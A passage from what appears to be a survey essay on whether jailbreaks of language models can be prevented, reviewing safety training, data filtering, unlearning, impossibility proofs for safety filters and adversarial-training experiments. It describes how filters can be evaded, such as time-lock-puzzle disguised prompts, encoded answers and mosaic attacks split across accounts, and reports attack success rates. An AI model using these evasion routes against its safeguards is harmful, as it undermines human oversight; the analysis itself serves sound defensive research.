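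The bound is very sensitive to the proportion of harmful answers. In the worked example, reducing their number from 81 to 41 lowers the bound from 85% to below 0.1%. Su and colleagues argue that harmful answers must be numerous because there are so many ways to phrase one, and that no hand-written collection of refusals could match their number. But a model can word refusals in ways that nobody wrote for it, and a refusal can continue with any harmless remark, so safe answers are just as easy to multiply. Counting wordings also exaggerates the danger, because rewording a recipe doesn't make it more useful to an attacker.

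### E-RLHF

Su and colleagues trace the survival of harmful answers to a common method of safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. The penalty keeps the model useful. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $e$, the ideal result of the training is

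$$p^*(e\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,e)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential factor is never zero, so any answer the reference model could give remains possible.

Training can still make a harmful answer very unlikely. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmful and a safe answer, the safe one earns one more unit of reward, and $\beta=0.1$. Training then makes the safe answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the harmful one. The harmful answer is still possible, but an attacker who sent only the plain request would need about 22,000 attempts on average to see it.

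The proposed remedy, E-RLHF, gives the reference model a safer version $x_s$ of each harmful prompt $x$, made by adding a sentence that asks for an ethical response. The model in training still receives the original prompt. In the formula, $p_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x_s)$ replaces $p_{\text{ref}}(e\mid x)$. Harmless prompts stay the same, and the change requires no extra training compute.

Su and colleagues tested it on a small open model based on Mistral 7B and used GPT-3.5 to identify harmful training prompts. They used HarmBench's harmful requests and the first 100 from a similar collection, AdvBench. The success rates below are averages over plain requests and ten kinds of attack. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness.

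| Training | HarmBench success rate | AdvBench success rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Standard method | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| E-RLHF, best added sentence | 36.95% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

The improvement is modest and depends heavily on the wording of the added sentence. The results in the table come from the best of four sentences. With the weakest, the success rates were 41.9% and 29.0%, almost the same as with the standard method. Adding the sentence to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe than the standard method in most cases. Using a protective system prompt lowered E-RLHF's HarmBench average to 30.7%, compared with 35.8% for the standard method with the same system prompt.

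Even the best version complied with 23.5% of HarmBench's plain requests, and the strongest attack still succeeded about half the time on both collections. The experiment also doesn't show that E-RLHF removes any answer from the support. Adding a sentence to a prompt changes the reference model's probabilities, but it doesn't reduce any of them to zero if the software can sample any token.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

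A developer could try to make the support assumption false by never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on a filtered set.

The filter first searched each document for suspicious keywords. The stronger version removed any document with at least two of them, about 8.4% of the main training set. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The whole procedure took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

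O'Brien and colleagues tested each model on 1,076 questions about biology relevant to weapons by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on subjects outside biology. The filter helped less on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

This result doesn't strictly contradict the support assumption, because the correct answer still has some probability. But the model can't distinguish it from the wrong ones, so an attacker who overcame every refusal would get a confidently worded guess. Filtering can therefore make a jailbreak much less harmful even if jailbreaks remain possible.

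The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text, and the models still performed worse on it than the unfiltered model had at the start. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They think good training material may be harder to obtain, because the research collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

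These were small models that had not learned to follow instructions, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. They suspect filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. No developer could remove every example of rudeness from the written record, and a model may need some examples to recognise what it should refuse.

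### Unlearning

Filtering requires training a model from scratch. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which takes far less compute. O'Brien and colleagues review earlier work in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo such safeguards.

Their tests included circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. It worked about as well as filtering against plain questions. But further training on Wikipedia text, which taught the model nothing about weapons, quickly undid it. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge.

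If knowledge returns after a little unrelated training, the model presumably never lost it. This supports Su and colleagues' assumption for models that learn dangerous material first and receive safety training later. The evidence is weaker for jailbreaks, because these attackers changed the model's parameters. A user who can only write prompts may be unable to reach knowledge that retraining would recover.

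### Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of a much larger model, so that releasing it would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

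Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far more capable than its predecessor. The removal achieved less than the biology filter, probably for several reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably retained what K3 knew about hacking. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot removed security data from two later stages of training but kept the general programming tasks. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as fixing one, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program.

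Maier notes that the test also gave the model the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task. Because much of the necessary information was supplied, the model needed skill more than memorised facts. The test didn't involve overcoming refusals, so the scores measure how much ability remained for a jailbreak to bring out, not how easily one would succeed.

### What removal costs and what a prompt can restore

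The information that filtering removes is a bigger drawback than the computing power it requires. The stronger biology filter discarded about one document in twelve, many of them presumably harmless, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may also help someone make a vaccine, so removing it deprives legitimate users too. A company that runs its own model could restore this knowledge for people it trusts by connecting the model to a restricted database only for them.

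Other users can supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the summary, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and put the summary in the prompt.

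O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document has less need of the model. That is convincing when the document contains the whole answer, but less so when the user needs help to understand it, combine it with others or adapt it to a particular purpose. A million-token context window has room for several textbooks, so longer inputs weaken this defence. Su and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this effect, because adding documents changes the concept. The experiment used single summaries and small models, so it doesn't show how much a leading model could learn from several textbooks.

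## Proofs that no safety filter can be perfect

Su and colleagues' theorem covers only the model, but many developers also use a safety filter, a separate program that blocks harmful inputs before the model reads them or harmful outputs before the user sees them. Since 2023, several groups have offered proofs that filters must fail too.

### The filter that refuses everything

A filter that blocks every prompt stops every jailbreak. Nobody would want to use it, but it disproves any claim that no filter can stop them all. A valid proof therefore has to require that the filter let some prompts through, and has to rely on that requirement. Otherwise the proof would also apply to the filter that blocks everything, which no harmful prompt gets past.

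In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a filter sound if it blocks everything the policy forbids, permissive if it passes everything the policy permits, and exact if it does both. A filter can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by blocking nothing. They add that blocking more is not always safer, because a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs.

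### Filters that run faster than the model

Adding a filter is a cheap way to deal with a newly found jailbreak because developers don't have to retrain the model, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains. Developers usually make the filter much smaller than the model to keep answers quick and affordable. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that for some models, attackers can exploit this difference in computing power.

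They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. It must also accept nearly all prompts from a varied source of innocent prompts, which rules out blocking everything. Finally, they assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many computers working side by side. A well-known one from 1996 asks for

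$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

which is the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $n$, the product of two large primes $p$ and $q$. Without knowing the primes, a solver has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times in a row, as far as anyone knows. The puzzle's maker, who knows them, can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. If $n$ has 2,048 bits, the maker then needs about 3,000 multiplications, even if $t$ is a billion.

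For any model and any suitable source of innocent prompts, Ball and colleagues construct an altered model and a way to disguise harmful requests. The altered model behaves like the original on nearly all innocent prompts, and it answers a disguised request as the original would answer the same request in plain words. No filter fast enough to meet the assumption can reliably tell disguised prompts from innocent ones, and the attacker needs no secret key.

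In the proof, the normally random choices a text generator makes when picking words encode a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request scrambled with the puzzle's solution. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the generator produces an ordinary-looking prompt. The altered model works out the choices from the text, solves the puzzle and unscrambles the request, which the filter doesn't have time to do.

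A disguised prompt must be long enough to contain the puzzle. Two 2,048-bit numbers take up about 4,100 bits, so if each token of an innocent prompt involved two bits of random choice, the prompt would need at least 2,000 tokens. Current models accept far longer prompts, and a longer context window does not make the theorem stronger.

It is less clear how much more computation the model must do than the filter. If the puzzle takes about $t$ steps to solve, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\epsilon}$, for some $\epsilon$ below 1 that Ball and colleagues don't specify. If $t$ is a trillion and we ignore constant factors, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million steps with $\epsilon=0.5$, or about 63 billion steps, a sixteenth of the model's work, with $\epsilon=0.9$. Real filters are much smaller than leading models, but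 we can't tell from the theorem whether they are small enough.

The main objection is that no ordinary chatbot searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. They also cite studies in which real models had unexpected modes of behaviour, though they acknowledge that the proof relies on a different mechanism. Their reply is convincing for a regulator that distrusts a developer, but less so for developers who filter their own models, since they have much more control over how those models work.

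Ball and colleagues also ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small open filters. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers rewrote the prompts in simple codes, Llama Guard let 66–88% through and ShieldGemma 78–92%, depending on the code. These codes are easy to break, so the filters probably failed because they lacked training on them, not because they lacked computing power. The figures count every prompt that passed the filter, whether or not a model would have given a harmful answer.

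In another test, each filter checked the uncoded prompts, then the answers to the prompts it had let through. Three models altered to comply with harmful requests wrote the answers. Between about 20% and 71% of the prompts got past both checks, depending on the filter and the model. Some of the answers that passed may have been harmless, in which case the filter was right to pass them.

### Filters as strong as the model

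The theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, because such a filter could solve the puzzle itself. The simplest version would run a copy of the model on the prompt and examine the answer. In Ball and colleagues' construction, that answer is in plain words, so even a small output filter might recognise it as harmful. The theorem about input filters doesn't cover a system that checks both prompts and answers.

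Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter can fail even if it uses much more computing time than the model. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or holds a private key that matches a public one, disguised prompts can get past any filter with a practical running time. But someone would have to build a model with such a back door.

These proofs don't cover a filter that reads the model's internal state. The altered model must unscramble a disguised request to answer it, and such a filter could look for the unscrambled request in that state. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internal state and computing resources comparable to the model's. They prove that filters without these can fail, but they don't prove that having both is enough.

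The title of an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), makes a broader claim than the theorem on input filters establishes. The theorem leaves open whether a separate, equally powerful model could do the judging.

### Harm that an output filter can't recognise

Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that neither can calculate how harmful an answer is. The calculation may take far longer than either could run, for example, when harm depends on events years later. The filter must also pass a set of harmless answers, so it can't block everything.

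The proof again uses an altered model, which hides harmful content in answers that look just like the harmless ones. This time the puzzle is too hard for the model or any practical filter to solve. Ball and colleagues define a measure of harm that solves the puzzle and scores the hidden content, so no practical filter can distinguish the harmful answers from the harmless ones.

The measure of harm is invented to fit the model, and it describes most jailbreaks poorly. If a person can read and follow instructions for building a bomb, a filter can read them too. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with less obvious harm, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

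The impossibility argument also extends to filters that edit prompts instead of blocking them. The proof for these filters assumes that some watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text, survives the filter's edits. If one does, a disguised request can survive them too. But no known watermark survives every possible edit, so the result may not apply to a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly.

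### Predicting what a program will do

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, offers three arguments against filters. One concerns policies that forbid computer programs according to what they do when they run. The paper points out that no filter can apply such a policy correctly to every program if programs can be of any length and use unlimited memory.

No filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmful. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which builds on Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a harmless program is followed by an instruction to delete the user's files, the combined program is harmful exactly when the original one stops. A perfect filter would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

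A filter can still stop every harmful program by blocking all programs, or all those it can't verify. Amer and colleagues analyze this tradeoff for a model that can produce every possible text. An exact filter, which blocks all forbidden outputs and nothing else, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide what the policy forbids. When no algorithm can, any filter that stops every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and any filter that passes every permitted output also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

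Amer and colleagues show that the result changes for real models because their outputs have a maximum length. There are only finitely many outputs up to a given length, so a table listing the correct verdict for each would be an exact filter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, the table would have about 10<sup>5,000</sup> entries. Nobody could build it, but because it exists in principle, undecidability alone doesn't rule out a perfect filter for a real model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, but they argue that checking what programs do is very hard in practice too, as decades of work on detecting malicious software have shown.

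The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter will be wrong. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some sound filter blocks permitted outputs as rarely as we like. This filter passes the permitted texts in a large finite list of likely outputs and blocks everything else. But a low average error rate offers little protection when an attacker chooses the inputs. If attackers account for one use in 10,000 and succeed half the time, one use in 20,000 produces a forbidden output, however well the filter handles ordinary requests.

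Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by controlling a program's actions instead of predicting them from its text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. For example, an operating system can refuse to delete files without anyone predicting whether a program will try. This doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with a recipe for a poison.

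### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument also applies to outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and that the filter doesn't know the code. They count an output as forbidden if the user could decode it into forbidden text. Under these assumptions, the policy must forbid either every output or none.

One possible code swaps a harmless sentence, such as "The weather is nice today", with a forbidden recipe of any length the model can produce, and leaves all other texts unchanged. A filter can't rule out that the user will decode the weather sentence into the recipe, so it must block the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the only filter that stops the forbidden content is one that blocks everything.

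But a user who could set up this particular code would already have the recipe and would learn nothing from the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't know the answer in advance and would have to use a general-purpose code. Text in such a code often looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. The filter may also be able to read the user's instructions for the code, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't apply to filters that examine prompts and answers together.

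Ball and colleagues' construction deals with part of this objection. In principle, it makes hidden content look like ordinary text without requiring the user and the model to agree on a secret code, but it needs the specially altered model.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

In the third argument, the user splits a harmful task into parts rather than using a secret code. A malicious program, for example, may consist of several functions that each have ordinary uses, and the user can ask for each one in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. They assume that the filter judges each answer separately and that the user knows how to divide the task and combine the results.

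In the extreme case, a filter permits only two answers. If the model follows the user's instructions about when to give each one, every answer conveys one bit. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would then take 8,000 questions. Only a filter that always returns the same answer leaks nothing, so this argument too excludes the filter that refuses everything.

The bit-by-bit version works only if the input filter allows the necessary instructions. The ordinary version requires expertise, because someone who doesn't know how a malicious program works may not know which parts to request. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and note that letting a model output single letters gives an attacker nothing new. A filter that reviewed a user's whole history might detect the pattern, but the user could spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

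A mosaic attack isn't strictly a jailbreak if the developer would allow each answer on its own, but it is still the most practical of Glukhov and colleagues' three arguments. They cite earlier work in which people used models in a similar way to produce phishing websites.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) offer two short proofs in *Jailbreak Paradox*, which they describe as work in progress. The first is meant to show that for some models, no classifier can detect jailbreaks with arbitrarily high accuracy. The classifier must also be accurate on harmless prompts, so it can't succeed by blocking every prompt.

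The proof starts with the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, where power includes both accuracy and good behaviour. If an excellent jailbreak classifier existed for this model, adding it and refusing whenever it detected a jailbreak would produce a better-behaved model. Rao and colleagues say this contradicts the assumption that the first model was the most powerful.

A perfect classifier leads to no contradiction. The improved model is then no longer open to jailbreaks, so it can be more powerful than every model that is. If the classifier is only very good, the improved model may still be open to jailbreaks. But then the proof works only if there is a most powerful model among those open to jailbreaks, and there may always be a more powerful one, just as there is always a larger whole number.

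In the second proof, Rao and colleagues claim that a model can never detect all jailbreaks of a stronger model, meaning one that is at least as good at everything and better at something. Their example is a jailbreak in Tamil, which a model that has never learned Tamil can't understand.

This doesn't follow from the definition either. A model may be better only at chess, which gives it no advantage in recognising jailbreaks. The weaker model could also stop the attack by blocking every prompt it can't read, although this would shut out people who write in Tamil. Ball and colleagues' theorem is a much more careful version of the same idea, because it specifies the difference in computing power and the harmless prompts that the filter must accept.

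Rao and colleagues tested the idea by trying three Tamil jailbreaks on three models, then having each model judge all nine answers. GPT-4o, the strongest, judged seven correctly, a version of Llama 2 trained on Tamil judged two correctly, and the ordinary Llama 2 none. GPT-4o was right about only one of its own three answers. The results fit the claim that weak models are poor judges of strong ones, but nine answers can't establish that a weaker model must always miss something.

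### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will evade it. He uses "guardrails" to mean all the rules and programs that restrict a system. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and his article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026. In a statement that June, NIST presented it as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

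The argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It assumes that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. It also assumes a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. Vassilev proves that some true statement related to the policy has no proof that the checker accepts. The proof works as follows:

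1. Choose a large number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some prompt $x$. The program then outputs $x$.
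3. The program needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed number for its other instructions. If $n$ is a million and the other instructions take 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. If the checker ever accepted the statement, this program would output a prompt that supposedly requires more than a million bits. The checker therefore never accepts it, although it is true for infinitely many prompts.

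This argument validly shows that the checker can't prove certain facts about program length, but it doesn't show that any harmful prompt gets past a filter. The unprovable statement isn't about harm, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a statement for the checker, but the proof uses the statement about program length.

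The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks everything, because that filter blocks infinitely many prompts. There are facts about the length of programs that its checker can't prove, yet no prompt gets through. Vassilev doesn't discuss this case. The theorem also applies to a policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb", which a simple program can enforce perfectly.

Vassilev offers a second version for systems with a limited context window, but it uses the same statement about program length and has the same problem. Choosing a policy that no algorithm can decide could repair the general idea. The argument would then repeat the results of Glukhov and Amer, including the exception for outputs of limited length.

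NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new jailbreaks take more resources than attackers have. That is sensible, but the theorem doesn't address the resources needed to find a jailbreak.

### The defense trilemma

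Some defences rewrite a dangerous prompt into a safe one instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a defence of this kind can't have all of the following properties:

- **Continuity:** it turns similar prompts into similar prompts.
- **Utility preservation:** it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- **Completeness:** after rewriting, every prompt is safe.

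They score each prompt by how badly the model behaves in response, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. They assume the score also changes continuously, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't fall into separate pieces. Utility preservation rules out a defence that replaces every prompt with the same harmless one.

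Suppose prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score equals its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. That prompt's score equals the threshold rather than falling below it, so the defence is incomplete. The general proof follows the same reasoning, and a computer has checked it.

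### Whether a boundary prompt is harmful

In this example, a defence could move every prompt above 0.5 down to exactly 0.5. It would be continuous and leave safe prompts unchanged. It would fail the definition of completeness only because the definition requires scores strictly below 0.5. If real harm began at 0.6, the defence would prevent all of it, though it would also rewrite some harmless prompts between 0.5 and 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is harmless if behaviour at the threshold is benign, and they recommend choosing the threshold accordingly.

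They also prove a stronger result, in which some prompts stay strictly above the threshold. It requires

$$G>\ell(K+1)$$

where $G$ is how steeply the score rises at the boundary, $K$ limits how far the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts, and $\ell$ is the most that the defence changes a score per unit of distance it moves a prompt. In the example all three equal 1, so the condition fails. The condition holds when the score rises steeply but the defence moves prompts in directions that barely lower it. It is not surprising that such a defence leaves some prompts unsafe.

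Bhatt and colleagues tested the result on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, which arranged prompts by how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. Of the map's 82 points, 66 were unsafe. One simulated defence moved the points almost at right angles (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which the score fell fastest. The three points that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did so, and the total number of unsafe points rose to 68. Another defence, which could make points jump up to eight steps across the map, left none unsafe, but the theorem didn't apply to it. Both defences only moved points on the map and didn't rewrite any prompts.

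### Whether text is continuous

Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no prompt halfway between "cat" and "dog". If we treat each prompt as a separate point, the space isn't connected and the theorem doesn't apply. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A defence that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties. The same method works for any number of separate prompts if the defence can tell which are unsafe.

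They reply that we can extend the scores of any finite set of prompts to a continuous score on a connected space, where the theorem holds. But this adds points between the prompts, and the boundary point may be one of them, in which case nobody could type it into a chatbot. It is also questionable whether harm varies continuously in real text, since changing two letters can make a harmful request harmless.

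Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for finite sets of prompts. A defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. The result is correct, but it describes what such a defence is supposed to do. In practice, the prompt the model receives doesn't show whether it was rewritten, so any program that looks for attacks must examine prompts before the defence rewrites them.

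The trilemma also doesn't cover filters that block prompts outright, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, or filters on the model's output. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also exclude safety training and human review.

Bhatt and colleagues do make one claim that resembles Rivasseau's. If prompts vary along $d$ dimensions and a defender divides each into $N$ intervals, there are $N^d$ cells to check. With 25 intervals, that is 625 cells for two dimensions and about 95 trillion for ten. They treat longer contexts as adding dimensions, so the work of defence would grow exponentially. But this assumes that the defender checks every cell separately, and they acknowledge that a defence that learns a general rule may avoid this growth.

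### Comparing the proofs

The table shows each proof's assumptions and whether it concerns the existence of jailbreaks, the effort they take, their success rate or their harm. None of the proofs gives a success rate against a real filter.

| Proof | Defences covered | Main assumption | Role of length | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, input filters | Filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the model solves hidden ones | The prompt must have room for a puzzle | Existence and cost: disguised prompts are cheap to make |
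| Ball and colleagues, output filters | Filters with any practical running time | Neither filter nor model can calculate the harm | No limit on input length needed | Existence, under an invented measure of harm |
| Glukhov and colleagues, programs | All filters that judge programs by what they do | Unlimited program length and memory | Fails if outputs have a maximum length | Existence of errors |
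| Glukhov and colleagues, codes | Output filters that don't know the code | The model can use any reversible code | Holds for any maximum output length | Existence |
| Glukhov and colleagues, harmless parts | Filters that judge each answer separately | The user can divide the task and combine the answers | Shorter answers require more questions | Existence, and partly cost and harm |
| Rao and colleagues | Jailbreak classifiers and weaker models | A most powerful jailbreakable model exists; weaker models miss some attacks | None | Existence, but the proofs have gaps |
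| Vassilev | Programs that check proofs | The policy blocks infinitely many prompts | Separate version for limited inputs | None: the result concerns program length |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Defences that rewrite prompts | Continuity and a connected space of prompts | None in the main theorem; exponential in a separate cost estimate | Existence of a boundary prompt, which may be harmless |

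## Experiments on training against short and long attacks

Experiments on adversarial training, mostly with small open models, measure how much protection a developer gets from training on a given number of attacks, or on attacks of a given length. None of these proofs measures that. In the experiments, training on a modest number of short attacks often protected a model against much longer attacks of the same kind, but left it more open to attacks of other kinds.

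### Where the square root comes from

Fu and colleagues claim that a model can resist attack suffixes of about $M$ tokens after training on suffixes of about $\sqrt{M}$ tokens. They proved a version of this for a simple one-layer transformer that predicts numbers instead of words.

The transformer's prompt contains $N$ worked examples, each a list of $d$ numbers with an answer. Each answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in its list. The weights stay the same within a prompt but change between prompts, so the transformer has to infer them from the examples to answer a new question. The attacker appends $M$ further examples, which stand for the tokens of a suffix, and can shift the numbers in each by a limited amount.

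Suppose the transformer trains against attacks with $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and then faces one with $M_{\text{test}}$. Its average squared error is at most

$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

provided $M_{\text{train}}$ is at most a fixed multiple of $N$. A simplified calculation, which ignores constant factors, explains the last term:

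1. The prediction is roughly an average over the examples in the prompt, so the training attack can shift it by about $s=M_{\text{train}}/N$.
2. The transformer can limit the damage by responding less strongly to all its examples. If its response is $r$, where 1 is the full response, its error is about $(1-r)^2+r^2s^2$. This is smallest at $r=1/(1+s^2)$, or about $1/s^2$ for a strong attack.
3. The test attack then shifts the prediction by about $r\,M_{\text{test}}/N$, which equals $N M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}^2$. Squaring this gives the last term of the bound.

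The term stays the same as long as $M_{\text{train}}^2$ grows in proportion to $M_{\text{test}}$. An attack four times as long therefore requires training attacks only twice as long, provided the ordinary part of the prompt keeps its length. If $N$ also quadrupled, the training attacks would have to be four times as long, which is still far from exponential growth.

The bound is loose. It is always at least four times the error of a transformer that ignores its prompt and predicts zero every time. In this theory, training also makes the transformer more robust by making it respond less to its prompt. The theorem limits the damage an attack can do, but it doesn't show that the trained transformer remains useful.

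### Attacks of up to 120 tokens

Fu and colleagues then tested the idea on five open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained six versions of each model, one each on suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, and attacked every version with suffixes of eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens. The tests used 100 harmful requests, and an attack succeeded if a classifier judged any of the model's ten answers to a request harmful. The search for a suffix ran for 500 steps in the tests but only 150 in training, so the test attacks were stronger as well as longer.

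When the same search method produced the training and test suffixes, the attack success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the test and training suffixes. The correlation was above 0.7 for all five models. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting.

The pattern is easiest to see in a further test on Vicuna 13B, a somewhat larger model:

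| Suffix length in training | 5-token attack | 20-token attack | 40-token attack | 80-token attack | 120-token attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 tokens | 11% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

The success rate would probably correlate with any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length, so a high correlation doesn't single out the square root. But the figures for Vicuna 13B fit the square root better than a simple ratio of lengths. After 20-token training, 80-token attacks succeeded 6% of the time. The simple ratio is the same for 20-token attacks after 5-token training, but those succeeded 30% of the time. The value of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ is the same for 5-token attacks after 5-token training, and those succeeded 11% of the time, which is much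 closer to 6%. With only two training lengths, many other formulas would fit too.

For two of the four other methods of finding suffixes, the correlation was significant on some models but not on others. For the other two, it was mostly absent, largely because training had already brought their success rates close to zero. Training on longer suffixes didn't always help. On Mistral 7B, one of these four methods succeeded 8–13% of the time after training on 20-token suffixes and 12–22% after training on 30-token ones.

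Training took 9 to 10 hours with 5-token suffixes, 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes, and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes. Making the suffixes ten times as long roughly doubled the training time.

The models also became less useful after adversarial training. Their answers to ordinary requests beat those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, close to half the time or more, which Fu and colleagues describe as comparable usefulness. In a later paper from the same laboratory, undefended versions of similar models won between 77% and 91% of these comparisons.

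### What this means for exponential growth

Rivasseau's claim is about the number of training examples, while the square-root result is about the length of each one. The experiment is still relevant to Rivasseau's claim because the number of examples was the same at every length. Each training run had 125 steps with eight attack prompts in each, or 1,000 in total. With the earlier vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, lengthening the suffix from 5 to 50 tokens multiplies the number of possible suffixes by 10<sup>225</sup>. A thousand examples can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes at either length, so the models must have learned something that extends to suffixes that weren't in their training data.

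Fu and colleagues didn't vary the number of attack prompts used in training, so we can't tell how many the models needed. Their longest attack was 120 tokens, or about 0.012% of a million-token context window. If training on 20-token suffixes is enough to defend against 120-token attacks, and the square-root rule holds for longer attacks, then defending against a million-token attack would require training on suffixes of about 1,800 tokens. But nobody has tested the rule near that length, and long attacks on real models don't usually consist of a single huge suffix found by automated search.

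### Training on changes inside the model

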